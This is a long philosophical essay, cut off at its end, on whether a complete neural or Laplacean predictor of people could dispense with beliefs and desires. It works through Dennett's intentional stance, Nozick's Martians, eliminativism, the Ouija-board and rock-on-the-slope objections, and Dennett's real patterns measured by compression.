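# Whether a Complete Physical Predictor of Human Beings Could Do Without Beliefs and Desires

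## Three ways of predicting a person, and the challenge from physics

Belief-desire psychology, which philosophers also call folk psychology, is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by what they believe and want. If a woman walks to the kitchen, for example, we usually explain it by saying that she wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge. Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether beliefs and desires are real features of people or a convenience we use because we know too little about brains.

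Suppose a machine uses a detailed model of this woman's brain to correctly predict every movement she will make, from her steps to the fridge to her frown when she finds the carton empty. The model represents cells, chemicals and currents, but not beliefs or desires. Does it leave out a fact about the woman, or only the way her neighbours talk about her? The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument that it would leave out something real. The question also matters in practice because a superintelligent AI might one day model people neuron by neuron, and those people would still want it to respect their wishes.

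### The stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three methods we can choose from to predict what a thing will do, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot she leaves on the burner. Dennett remarks that it is a dogma of the physical sciences that this method always works in principle (he sets quantum indeterminacy aside as a minor complication). For most complicated things, it is hopeless in practice.

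The design stance predicts what a thing will do by assuming that it will work as designed, without considering its physics. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. Such predictions hold only while the clock is in working order. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, to use Dennett's example, one has to go back to physics to predict what it will do.

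Taking the intentional stance, a step further from the machinery, means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) had introduced the idea a decade earlier with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could in principle predict its move by tracing the electrical energies through the computer, or by following the program instruction by instruction. Even in 1971 the best programs were too complex for anyone to do either, including the people who had written them. But an opponent could work out which move would be best, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer had, and expect that move. This assumes that the design is good, as well as in working order, so the prediction can also fail because the program has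 a blind spot that nobody would find by thinking about good chess.

Nearly everyone uses the intentional stance to predict people nearly all the time, and it works better at some levels of detail than others. Someone using it will not predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but may predict with high confidence which side the politician will take. Dennett counts this coarseness as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out muscles and vocal cords requires no information about them.

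### What a system ought to believe and want

This method depends on knowing which beliefs and desires to attribute. Dennett's rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires the system *ought* to have, "given its place in the world and its purpose". Roughly, it ought to believe all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. If a man watched somebody load a gun, we assume he believes the gun is loaded, and it would take an extraordinary explanation to convince us that he doesn't. False beliefs are exceptions, and each has its own history, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may be wrong about when his train leaves because he believes, rightly, that a normally reliable friend told him the time.

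To attribute desires, one starts with a stock list (survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment) and adds whatever the system believes will help it get them. Speech allows much finer attributions. Nobody could credit a diner with a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy if the diner had not ordered them. One also assumes at first that the person is perfectly rational, and revises this downwards as their behaviour requires.

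The "ought" refers to what a well-designed creature in that position would believe and want, not to a moral duty. Dennett assumes that natural selection has brought people fairly close to this standard. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from 1981, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating something and then avoids every food that looks similar may hold many false beliefs and still do very well.

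Stich's cases about desire are even more awkward. Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar at the checkout and eats it. Brown collects spiders, which he does not even find pretty, and gives up his vacation to hunt for one in the Nevada desert although he dislikes the heat. It would be strange to say that either man *ought* to want what he wants, but each clearly wants it.

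Dennett allows for such people. He writes that bizarre or harmful desires need a special story, just as false beliefs do. This helps preserve the predictions more than it helps preserve the rule. Anyone who has watched Smith at other checkouts will predict him correctly, but only by relying on what Smith is like rather than on what a sensible person in his place would want. A machine that followed the rule and attributed to people the desires they ought to have would sometimes serve desires they don't have.

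### The lectern, and the cleverer observer

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. He recognises that this threatens to make everything a believer, even the lectern in the hall where he is speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does stay put, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour perfectly.

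So predictive success cannot be enough to show that something has beliefs and desires. According to Dennett, the lectern does not qualify because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

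Whether the intentional stance adds predictive power depends on who is predicting. A householder may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room warmer, while an engineer who understands the mechanism can do without the thought. A Laplacean predictor, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is an imagined observer who knows the full physical state of the world and its laws and can compute every later state. Such an observer would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to people than the engineer needs to attribute wants to the thermostat. If a thing counts as a believer only where the intentional stance adds predictive power, then people are believers for one another but not for the Laplacean predictor, and belief looks like a side effect of human ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett, using the example of Martians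 who predict us by physics alone.

Dennett's early wording had invited the objection. In 1971 he held that a thing counts as an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of an observer who wants to make sense of its behaviour. Ten years later, to discourage that reading, he argued that people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed if they did is perfectly objective.

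The stance does succeed objectively with people, but it would succeed just as objectively with the lectern. The lectern failed the test because the stance was redundant there, and redundancy depends on what the predictor already knows. For a Laplacean predictor the stance is redundant everywhere, so every human being is in the lectern's position. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested a way to accept this. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he treats intentional concepts as meaningful only within approximate theories and rejects the demand that they have exact truth conditions in every possible state of the world. This is a fair defence against pedantic objections, but it does not settle whether an observer who needs no approximations would lose anything by dropping them. To show that such an observer would, Dennett needs a difference between people and lecterns that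 does not depend on how much the observer knows. He proposes that human behaviour contains a pattern that exists whether or not anybody needs it for prediction.

### The view that there are no beliefs

Eliminative materialists hold that beliefs and desires belong to a false theory that neuroscience will replace. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) first argues that belief-desire psychology is a theory with its own laws, such as the law that anyone who fears that something is so desires that it not be so. He then judges it as he would any other theory. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how infants learn, and that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. He adds that its categories show no sign of fitting together with physics, chemistry and biology, which do fit with one another. Churchland compares it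 to alchemy, whose practitioners had some skill with metals but were badly wrong about why their recipes worked.

When a theory falls, its old terms may be kept or dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light, which physicists came to identify with electromagnetic radiation, with demons, which we decided had never existed because modern accounts of mental disorder have no place for them. Eliminativists expect us to reach the same conclusion about beliefs as we did about demons. Churchland's list of failures is weaker support for that than it seems, since a theory can fail to explain sleep and still be right about why someone went to the fridge. He claims only that the case for elimination deserves to be taken very seriously.

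Churchland grants that ordinary people explain and predict each other "with a facility and success that is remarkable", and Dennett builds his whole account on that success. But Churchland suspects that the success owes a good deal to selective application and forced interpretation, while Dennett takes it to reveal something objective in the behaviour. More examples of successful everyday prediction will therefore not settle their disagreement.

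### What "dispensable" can mean

Much confusion comes from asking whether beliefs and desires are dispensable without specifying for what purpose. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* quotes a 1987 passage in which Dennett sums up a position close to that of the logician W. V. O. Quine: strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, yet talk of them is "practically indispensable". Such talk is indispensable in this sense to human beings because of their limits, so a machine without those limits might not need it.

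Belief and desire are dispensable for *prediction* if one could forecast behaviour without them. A Laplacean predictor can do so by stipulation, which nobody in the debate denies. The machine in the kitchen is a neural-level predictor, which works from a detailed model of one person's brain and does not track every particle. Because it leaves things out, it needs summary quantities that carry the relevant information from one moment to the next. Churchland imagines a future neuroscience of this sort, in which brain states are "solids" moving through a space of four or five dimensions. In that science an exact accounting is out of reach, but the obvious approximations predict behaviour very well in the short term. Whether good summary quantities would look anything like beliefs and desires is an open empirical question, and the Laplacean case cannot answer it because it requires no summary.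 A neural-level predictor also omits the world outside the brain, so it may be unable to predict what the woman does this afternoon if that depends on who rings the doorbell.

Belief and desire are dispensable for *explanation* if one could understand why behaviour occurs without them. Dennett concedes that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology", because it presupposes the rationality that psychology ought to explain. He predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. But the same prediction would hold for any Martians with whom we could converse, so we learn nothing from it about how a human brain does arithmetic. His concession covers only explanations that describe a mechanism. Someone who asks why a mathematician wrote "35" rather than "34" may be content to hear that she knew the answer and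 wanted to give it, and it is a further question whether any account of neurons could replace that reply.

The remaining sense is dispensability for *respect*, which concerns whether one could act in accordance with what people want without attributing wants to them. Suppose the machine forecasts that Smith will buy the chocolate, eat it and spend a week in hives. Even a flawless forecast may give no guidance on whether respecting Smith means leaving the bar on the counter or hiding it. To respect a preference, one must be able to say what the person prefers. In Smith's case, that means saying that he wants both to eat the chocolate and to avoid the hives, and saying something about how the two desires compare. A list of his future movements contains none of this, at least not in a form anyone could act on.

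In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett writes that our whole conception of people as moral agents with dignity, freedom and responsibility "stands or falls" on whether they can truly be said to have beliefs and desires. Churchland is less worried. He argues that eliminative materialism would not end normative concerns, and that a mature neuroscience would let people rebuild them at "a more revealing level of understanding". He mainly means standards of good thinking, and he does not explain what would happen to preferences. To extend his claim to Smith, one would have to find a state, described in the terms of the new neuroscience, that can be for one outcome and against another, and that Smith's neighbours, or a machine, could satisfy or frustrate.

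## The Martians' contest with an Earthling

In Nozick's objection, as Dennett retells it, vastly more intelligent Martians arrive on Earth and understand us as completely as clever engineers understand a thermostat. Where we see brokers, buildings and bids on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles. They can predict days ahead which ink marks will appear on the paper tape labelled "Closing Dow Jones Industrial Average". They never treat any of the moving bodies as wanting or believing anything. Nozick asks whether, from their point of view, we would be believers.

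Dennett grants that the Martians could make their forecasts, but argues that they would still miss patterns in human behaviour that can be described only from the intentional stance. One of his examples is a stockbroker's order, which the broker could have placed with quite different finger movements and the same effect on the market. Another is a contest in which Dennett tries to get the Martian himself to notice that he is missing something.

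### Mrs Gardner's telephone

A Martian and an Earthling watch the same kitchen and each other. The telephone rings and Mrs Gardner answers it. She greets the caller as "dear", repeats that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two human beings will get out, one holding a paper bag containing a bottle of alcoholic fluid.

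The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate far more. For example, he has to work out another vehicle's collision course with the car over some hundreds of metres, before the car slows at an intersection five miles from the house and the two miss each other. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection or the shop, yet she expects that whoever gets out of the car to buy the bottle will get back in.

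Dennett writes that this performance "would look like magic" to the Martian. He compares it to a story by Somerset Maugham in which a servant meets Death in the market at Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him that night. To an observer without the intentional stance, the car's arrival after so many turns and near misses would seem just as fated. Dennett thinks fatalists are wrong but "almost right", because some patterns in human affairs impose themselves, "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", and persist through physical disturbances.

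Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. From one side of a short telephone call, the Earthling correctly predicts what will happen in the drive an hour later.
2. She has almost none of the physical information that the Martian needed to make the same prediction.
3. She could do this regularly, so it isn't luck. Some regularity connects what she heard with what happened, and it holds across all sorts of traffic and shop queues that she knows nothing about.
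4. The Martian has calculated one particular course of events. That calculation does not contain the regularity, so he cannot explain her success.
5. The regularity is that people do what will get them what they want if their beliefs are true, and nobody can describe it in any other terms.
6. A Martian without the concepts of belief and desire therefore misses something objective about people.

A single success could be luck, and Dennett admits that the Earthling's prediction is a bit risky, but it is easy to imagine her repeating it in a hundred kitchens. Another of Dennett's examples makes it less plausible that she has merely noticed that cars tend to arrive after calls of this kind. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve the Secretary of his duties pending investigations,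 and that people would write editorials about it and other people would write letters about the editorials. Nothing like this has ever happened, so a tally of past cases would not be enough to make these predictions.

The argument is about explanation. The Martian ties the contest, and his prediction about the car is correct down to the last particle. If he is missing anything, it is an explanation of how the Earthling, who knew so little, was also right.

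### The Ouija board

The Martian in this story calculates the husband, the car and the shop, but apparently not the Earthling beside him. A member of the audience in Oxford pointed this out to Dennett. If the Martian includes the Earthling in his calculations, her prediction cannot surprise him, because he will have worked out in advance every signal she gives in making it. (Martians talk by modulating X-rays, and Dennett's Earthling has learnt to do the same.)

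Dennett accepts this in a note, but asks us to picture the Martian writing down his results. The Earthling's prediction would appear on the page one Martian word at a time, as if on a Ouija board. The Martian could read the sentence and would know from his other calculations that it was true. But he would be baffled by how this chunk of mechanism produced a true sentence while so "informationally isolated" from the events that he himself had needed to know about.

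This reply is partly right. Knowing that the Earthling will produce a certain sentence is different from knowing why the sentence is true. The Martian has one calculation that predicts the sentence and another that predicts the car, and he can see that they agree. That does not explain why they agree, and making either calculation more precise would not help.

But what the Earthling overhears is more closely connected to the car's arrival than Dennett suggests. The husband's brain produced the words that Mrs Gardner repeated in the kitchen, and the same brain later steers the car. A Martian who traces causes backwards will find this common origin without thinking about beliefs, much as one might discover that two clocks agree because the same person set them. But he won't learn why the arrival still matches the words despite so much interference in between. To learn that, he would have to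 rerun the calculation with different traffic or a closed shop and see that the car still comes.

The Martian can do this. A being who can calculate what will follow from the present can also calculate what would have followed from a slightly different present. He could then discover that after calls of this kind a car arrives, more or less whatever happens on the way. He would still have to say which calls are of this kind and which arrivals count as the same outcome. He might need the concepts of belief and desire for that, but the Ouija board gives us no reason to think so. The reply works only against a Martian who calculates nothing beyond the actual course of events, and Dennett does not explain why the Martians would stop there.

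### The rock on the slope

Dennett seems to allow his Martian only one method of prediction, which is to start from the present state, apply the laws to get the next state, and repeat. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) call this mechanism-forward reasoning and object to the restriction in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*. They show that a Martian with only this method would find far simpler predictions miraculous.

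Their example is a rock rolling down a rugged slope with a line painted across it halfway down. An Earthling glances at the slope, sees nothing the rock could get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross the line on its way to the bottom. The Martian simulates the rock's exact path from its shape and the details of the surface, and finds that she was right without knowing any of those details. He ought to be as amazed as he was in the kitchen, even though nobody thinks the rock wants to reach the bottom.

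Nearly every step of the argument about Mrs Gardner applies to the rock. The Earthling has little information, could succeed regularly, and relies on a regularity that holds however the rock bounces and that a single calculated path does not contain. Only the claim about belief and desire fails for the rock. Since the Martian would be equally amazed in this case, where the claim is plainly false, his amazement cannot be evidence for it. His amazement shows only that he has no coarse-grained way of reasoning.

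McGregor and Chrisley propose giving the Martian a method they call temporal interpolation. He would take where a thing starts, where he expects it to end up, and some limits on how it can move, and work out what happens in between. This requires no concept that a physicist would find suspicious. It would also make the Earthling's prediction in the kitchen seem much less magical. Once the Martian had noticed where husbands end up after calls like this one, he could infer, without following every vehicle, that this husband would soon be on the road.

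The objection undermines Dennett's evidence but does not refute his conclusion. McGregor and Chrisley say that a Martian who could reason well enough to see nothing miraculous about the rock would not necessarily reason in terms of something like beliefs and goals. They think certain systems do call for such reasoning, and argue for this separately with an imaginary blob that follows a ball. Dennett could therefore answer that the husband differs from the rock in a way that matters.

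Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the best account of that difference. His "unity condition" says that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may seek food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Chemistry can explain each episode, and in one respect does so better, because its principles are wider and deeper. But no single chemical explanation covers all the food-seeking and nothing else, whereas someone who knows what the animal wants can predict that "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett contrasts this with a creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, attributing wants and thoughts to the creature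 adds nothing to the explanation.

By this test the rock does even worse than the tentacles. Its possible paths look very different, but one physical description covers them all, namely that gravity pulls it downhill and nothing on the slope is big enough to stop it. The husband's possible routes share no such description. If a road is closed he will take another, if the car won't start he may call a taxi, and if the shop has shut he may borrow a bottle from a neighbour. They have in common that each would get him home with the boss and some wine.

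*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) draws a similar contrast by weighing simplicity against accuracy. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and is plausibly a more accurate guide to what the apple would do in other circumstances. But when a person buys a cup of coffee, an explanation in terms of cells is far more complex than saying that she wanted coffee and believed that buying it was the best way to get it. The gain in accuracy is too small to justify the added complexity.

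This is a good reason for human beings to treat people and apples differently, but it is less obviously a reason for the Martian, who has no trouble with complexity. Bennett's condition suits Dennett's argument better, because it concerns whether the physical description unites the cases, however easy that description is to use. But a Martian could list every physical state that leads to wine on the Gardners' table and call the list a description. Whether the list unites those states depends on what we mean by a pattern.

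Another difference is that the husband can be wrong about his surroundings, while the rock has no view of the slope to be mistaken about. Suppose his usual shop has closed early, and the Earthling knows this but the husband doesn't. She will predict that he drives there first and then looks elsewhere. A Martian who reasons only from the usual outcome, wine at home, would expect him to go straight to a shop that is open. To predict the route correctly, the Martian has to consider how things seem to the husband as well as how they are.

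Dennett could use both answers, but the unity condition would conflict with his claim, in the same essay, that the intentional stance works on thermostats and, a little, even on lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but that one can trick it into taking a second-best path. Bennett thinks that making the unity condition official would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". Dennett, however, insists that the differences between thermostats and people, though enormous, are differences of degree. If so, the Martian misses the same kind of thing about thermostats as about people, but much less of it.

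### Whether the Martians could lack the concepts

In the Ouija-board reply, the Martian can be baffled only if he reads the marks on his page as a true sentence and takes the Earthling to have told him something. If he treated the Earthling's X-rays as he treats everything else, he would have a burst of radiation and later a car, with nothing left to explain, because radiation isn't true or false.

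Dennett calls a version of this problem a serious flaw in the thought experiment. To compete with the Earthling at prediction, the Martian must recognize that she has an opinion about the outcome and wants to win. If he sees this in one Earthling, it is hard to explain why he doesn't see it in the others. Dennett suggests that the Earthling could disguise herself as a Martian and rely on her hosts' "species-chauvinism" to keep them from suspecting that other humans have beliefs and desires too. But he thinks the flaw is more instructive than this repair, and he turns it into a second argument.

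Dennett argues that the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they fail to apply them to us, because they observe, theorise, predict and communicate, and beings that do these things view themselves as having beliefs and desires. He allows that a being can take the physical stance towards itself, as long as it also keeps up the intentional stance. He credits the philosopher Stuart Hampshire with the point that it must also take the intentional stance towards its fellows if it intends to learn what they know.

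The weak step is inferring that anyone who does these things must view himself as doing them. A dog presumably believes that its dinner is in the bowl without having any concept of belief, and the same might be true of a physicist. McGregor and Chrisley imagine an "ultra-scientist" who reasons well about physical behaviour but cannot apply the vocabulary of agency and mind to anything else. They consider the objection that nobody could do science in that condition. They reply that what matters is whether her inferences need premises about beliefs, and argue that these inferences do not. A Martian who calculates where his own hand will move must still judge whether the calculation is correct, which means taking something to be true, but he can do this without describing it as judging.

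Dennett has a better argument from communication. Even McGregor and Chrisley admit that blindness to agency would probably prevent their scientist from using language appropriately. Two Martians who disagree about a forecast need some way to distinguish how things are from how one of them takes them to be, and drawing that distinction is a large part of what the concept of belief is for.

Dennett needs the Martians to be both all-knowing and sociable, but Laplacean physicists have no reason to disagree with one another. Hampshire's point concerns somebody who wants to learn what others know, and a Martian who can calculate everything, including whatever his colleagues are about to emit, has nothing to learn from them. If we imagine the Martians comparing results and making bets as colleagues, they start to look like very good scientists of the ordinary kind, without the full powers that Nozick's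 objection requires. It is hard to see what they would talk about if they had those powers.

Creatures might also live together in complicated ways without describing one another as believers. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* (Slors, 2015) develops a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne that distinguishes beings whose behaviour we can aptly describe in terms of beliefs from beings who can give such descriptions. Slors says that, in principle, a community could train its members in elaborate social responses without having any words for beliefs. Wilfrid Sellars's "Myth of Jones" starts from such a community, whose members recognise only behaviour and dispositions to behave until they learn to ascribe beliefs, which helps them predict one another better. Slors finds it hard to imagine that human beings ever lived like this. The Martians differ from us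 because they already predict one another perfectly, so ascribing beliefs would not make their predictions more accurate.

In another note, Dennett considers beings that have no use for communicating, predicting or observing. He says there might be marvellous and invulnerable entities like this, but "I cannot see what would lead us to call them intelligent". That seems fair, but these entities predict nothing, so they don't count against his argument. Something that predicted everything and communicated with nobody would be a harder case for him. The machine in the kitchen would come close if it wrote its forecasts to a file that nobody opened.

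Dennett could deny that this machine is intelligent, but then his argument does not apply to it, and we can ask Nozick's question again with the machine in place of the Martians. If he says instead that anything that predicts so well must be intelligent, we might find the intentional stance useful for predicting the machine, and by his account it would be a believer. But our being able to describe the machine this way would not give it the concept of belief, so it can lack that concept on either answer. The contest cannot reveal this lack, because the machine has no opponent whose predictions could seem like magic to it.

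### Who adopts the stance?

Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance begin with a decision to treat something as a rational agent, and deciding is something that creatures with beliefs and desires do. If the Martian has adopted the stance towards us, he presumably believes certain things about us and wants to predict what we will do. On Dennett's account, what makes it true that he has those beliefs is that somebody who took the stance towards him would predict him well. But then we can ask what makes it true that this observer has beliefs.

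McGregor and Chrisley notice this regress in their own account but set it aside, describing their scientist in intentional terms without saying what justifies that description. Slors, who first made the charge against Dennett in 1996, now describes the problem as a vicious circle. According to Dennett, one can discern beliefs only from the intentional stance. Slors argues that we therefore understand the concept of belief only because we can take the stance, so we cannot use that concept to explain what taking the stance is.

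Dennett's test is whether the stance *would* succeed if somebody adopted it, so the regress does not require an endless line of actual observers. The account is still circular, and how serious that is depends on what he is claiming. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, reads him as holding that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to the person. The interpreter's judgement is itself a belief, so belief appears on both sides of the definition. Byrne compares this to the view that a state of affairs is good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. Such a statement may be true, and even knowable without investigation, but it does not tell us what belief consists in.

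Dennett seems to want more than that, since he writes that being predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a true believer. He also needs more than that to answer Nozick. If the Martian has overlooked only what an ideal interpreter would say about us, he can easily find it out by calculating the interpreter's verdict word by word, as he calculated the Earthling's prediction.

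To escape the circle, one has to specify what the stance picks out without using the words "belief" and "desire". Bennett would state conditions that the behaviour has to meet. He says we could then "demote" the notion of a stance, since behaviour can meet a condition whether or not anybody adopts a stance. McGregor and Chrisley, who also complain that Dennett defines the stance by belief and belief by the stance, start from the physical behaviour of systems and ask what sort of reasoning predicts it. Slors looks to social life, where people train one another to respond in very specific ways to things and to each other, and use "belief" and "desire" to classify those responses. One could in principle describe when people use these words without presupposing what they mean, though Slors admits that this may be "unbelievably difficult" in practice.

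If Bennett or McGregor and Chrisley are right, the Martian could arrive at something like our concepts just by studying how we behave. If Slors is right, taking the intentional stance is part of a human form of life, and only humans can do it. The Martians might have their own practice for dealing with one another, but its terms need not correspond to belief and desire. The fact that they communicate would then no longer show that they have our concepts.

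### Whether the Martian must apply them to us

Dennett admits that even Martians who have the concepts of belief and desire might fail to recognise us as intentional systems. It is not obvious what mistake they would be making, but he hints that it would be prejudice. If a Martian attributes beliefs to his colleagues because of how they behave, and we behave in similar ways, it seems arbitrary not to attribute beliefs to us.

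The Martian can reasonably reply that he takes the intentional stance towards his colleagues because he wants to learn from them and bet against them, and that he wants to do neither with us. Dennett himself says that whether the stance is unavoidable depends on one's interests. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical paper on agency, also treats the stance as optional, and adds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. A Martian who decided to treat us as agents would still have to choose an interpretation. His position would change if he wanted to deal with us. To bet with Mrs Gardner, for example, he would need to know what stake she would accept.

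Byrne's reading of Dennett offers a quicker way to show that the Martian is wrong. On this reading, the ideal interpreter is an idealised human being, an invisible onlooker who follows our everyday methods without error and may use hidden cameras. Her judgement settles what a person believes, so a Martian who sees no believers on Earth is mistaken. This removes the relativity that Nozick complained of, but only by making a human being the standard. Dennett had said that deciding who is a believer on "parochial grounds" would be intolerable, and a Martian might well think this ground parochial.

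Whether the Martian is obliged to do anything may matter less than it seems. In *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore find it mysterious that taking a stance could create or abolish a fact. They are criticising what Dennett says about evolution, but their point applies here too. If Mr Gardner believes that his boss is coming to dinner, he believes it whatever stance the Martian takes, and if he has no beliefs, the Martian cannot give him one by changing stance. Dennett agrees at least that the patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them". To show that they are, he needs a test for patterns that does not depend on what would baffle a Martian or whom the Martian talks to.

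## Patterns as short descriptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes his test for whether a pattern exists from the mathematics of data compression. Data contain a pattern if there is a shorter description of them than an item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, illustrate this with two strings of a million digits. One records the tosses of a fair coin, and nobody can report it without giving nearly every toss. The other repeats 01 throughout, so "print 01 half a million times" is enough to reproduce it.

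The length of the shortest computer program that prints a string is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. If that program is about as long as the string itself, the string is random and has no pattern. The choice of programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is.

Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2^900 strings of 900 binary digits but fewer than 2^890 programs shorter than 890 digits, so any language can shorten at most about one string in a thousand by more than ten digits. Naming the strings doesn't avoid this limit. The letter F could stand for one particular string, but a code that covers every string needs 2^900 names, most of them about as long as the strings themselves.

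A short program that produces a string proves that the string has a pattern, but there is no general way to prove that a string has none. Some shorter program may still be running, and no method can always tell whether it will finish. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not computable, as Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*. A real pattern might exist that no observer ever detects.

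### The bar code

Dennett prints six frames of black and white dots. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, printed by the same rule of ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Without noise, the rule produces five black squares, a pattern he names "bar code". He then varies the amount of noise in the printing. Frame D is almost perfect, A and C have 25% noise, and F looks no different from pure noise.

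Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send the rule and then the exceptions to it. How much this saves depends on the noise. If the noise flips each dot independently with the same probability *p*, which both sender and receiver know, the best possible code for the exceptions takes 900 × H(*p*) bits on average, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the entropy of a single flip.

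| Chance that a dot flips | Flipped dots on average | Bits for the exceptions | Saving before paying for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

Sending the rule also takes bits. If it takes 40, using the bar code no longer shortens the message once about 38% of the dots flip. At 50%, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so the receiver learns nothing from the rule.

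Dennett suggests sending the exceptions by number ("dots 57, 88" and so on). That takes ten bits per exception, so at 10% noise the ninety exceptions would use up all 900 bits and there would seem to be no pattern. A better code can specify the same exceptions in 422 bits. The criterion therefore has to refer to the best possible description, not just one that somebody has tried. We can't rely on our eyes to find patterns either. Dennett remarks that a noisy frame written in hexadecimal would be hard to tell from a random series, because hexadecimal groups the dots in fours, which don't line up with the bars of ten.

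The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has run a similar test on image files. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces his six increasingly noisy checkerboards, each 65 KB uncompressed. Compression shrinks the first five to 1, 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB but leaves the noisiest at 65 KB, so having a pattern is evidently a matter of degree.

The last row of the table is right only for truly random noise, and Dennett admits that his is pseudo-random. A computer generates such noise with a short program that always gives the same series from the same starting number. Anyone who had his program and its starting number could describe even frame F exactly in what might be far fewer than 900 bits.

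### Brevity and error

We often want less than an exact copy. In Dennett's example, one person wants every exception in frame A, another is content with "bar code with 25% noise", and a third ignores the noise and just says "bar code". All three describe a real pattern, but the more detailed descriptions are longer.

Scientists make this choice constantly. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) gives the example of the height of the sea. The simplest pattern is an ellipsoid about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the earth's rotation, but this pattern leaves large errors. The uneven distribution of mass inside the earth produces a more complicated pattern of hills and valleys, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Tides, winds and currents account for still smaller differences, such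 as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Each step makes the description longer and the errors smaller.

Gładziejewski measures the trade-off by adding the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Statisticians choose between models by this sum, a method closely related to Bayesian inference. Gładziejewski's example is the string 0110111001101110, which takes sixteen bits to list in full. The model "repeat 01" takes two bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, while "repeat 01101111" takes eight bits and gets two wrong. He counts one bit for each mistake, so the totals are twelve and ten, and the longer model is better.

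Counting the bits for mistakes this way is a deliberate simplification, but it makes a big difference, because correcting a mistake also requires saying where it is. By the entropy formula, locating two mistakes in sixteen digits takes about nine bits. The longer model then takes seventeen bits in total and doesn't shorten the description. A model that makes mistakes usually needs a lot of data before it saves as many bits as it takes to state the model.

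Dennett makes the same point with two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, perhaps richer, because he has time to place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation is practical. He adds that two interpretations of one person's mind might differ in the same way.

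Belief-desire psychology is a pattern like Jones's, very brief and often wrong. A more accurate pattern can exist in the same data without making this one unreal, which answers the complaint that a truer account of people would be wrong less often.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to get from frames of dots to minds. The game is a grid of square cells, each on or off, that changes in ticks. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. This is the game's only law. Anyone who knows the state of the grid and applies the law carefully can predict every later state without error, so the physical stance predicts perfectly here and every observer is a Laplacean predictor.

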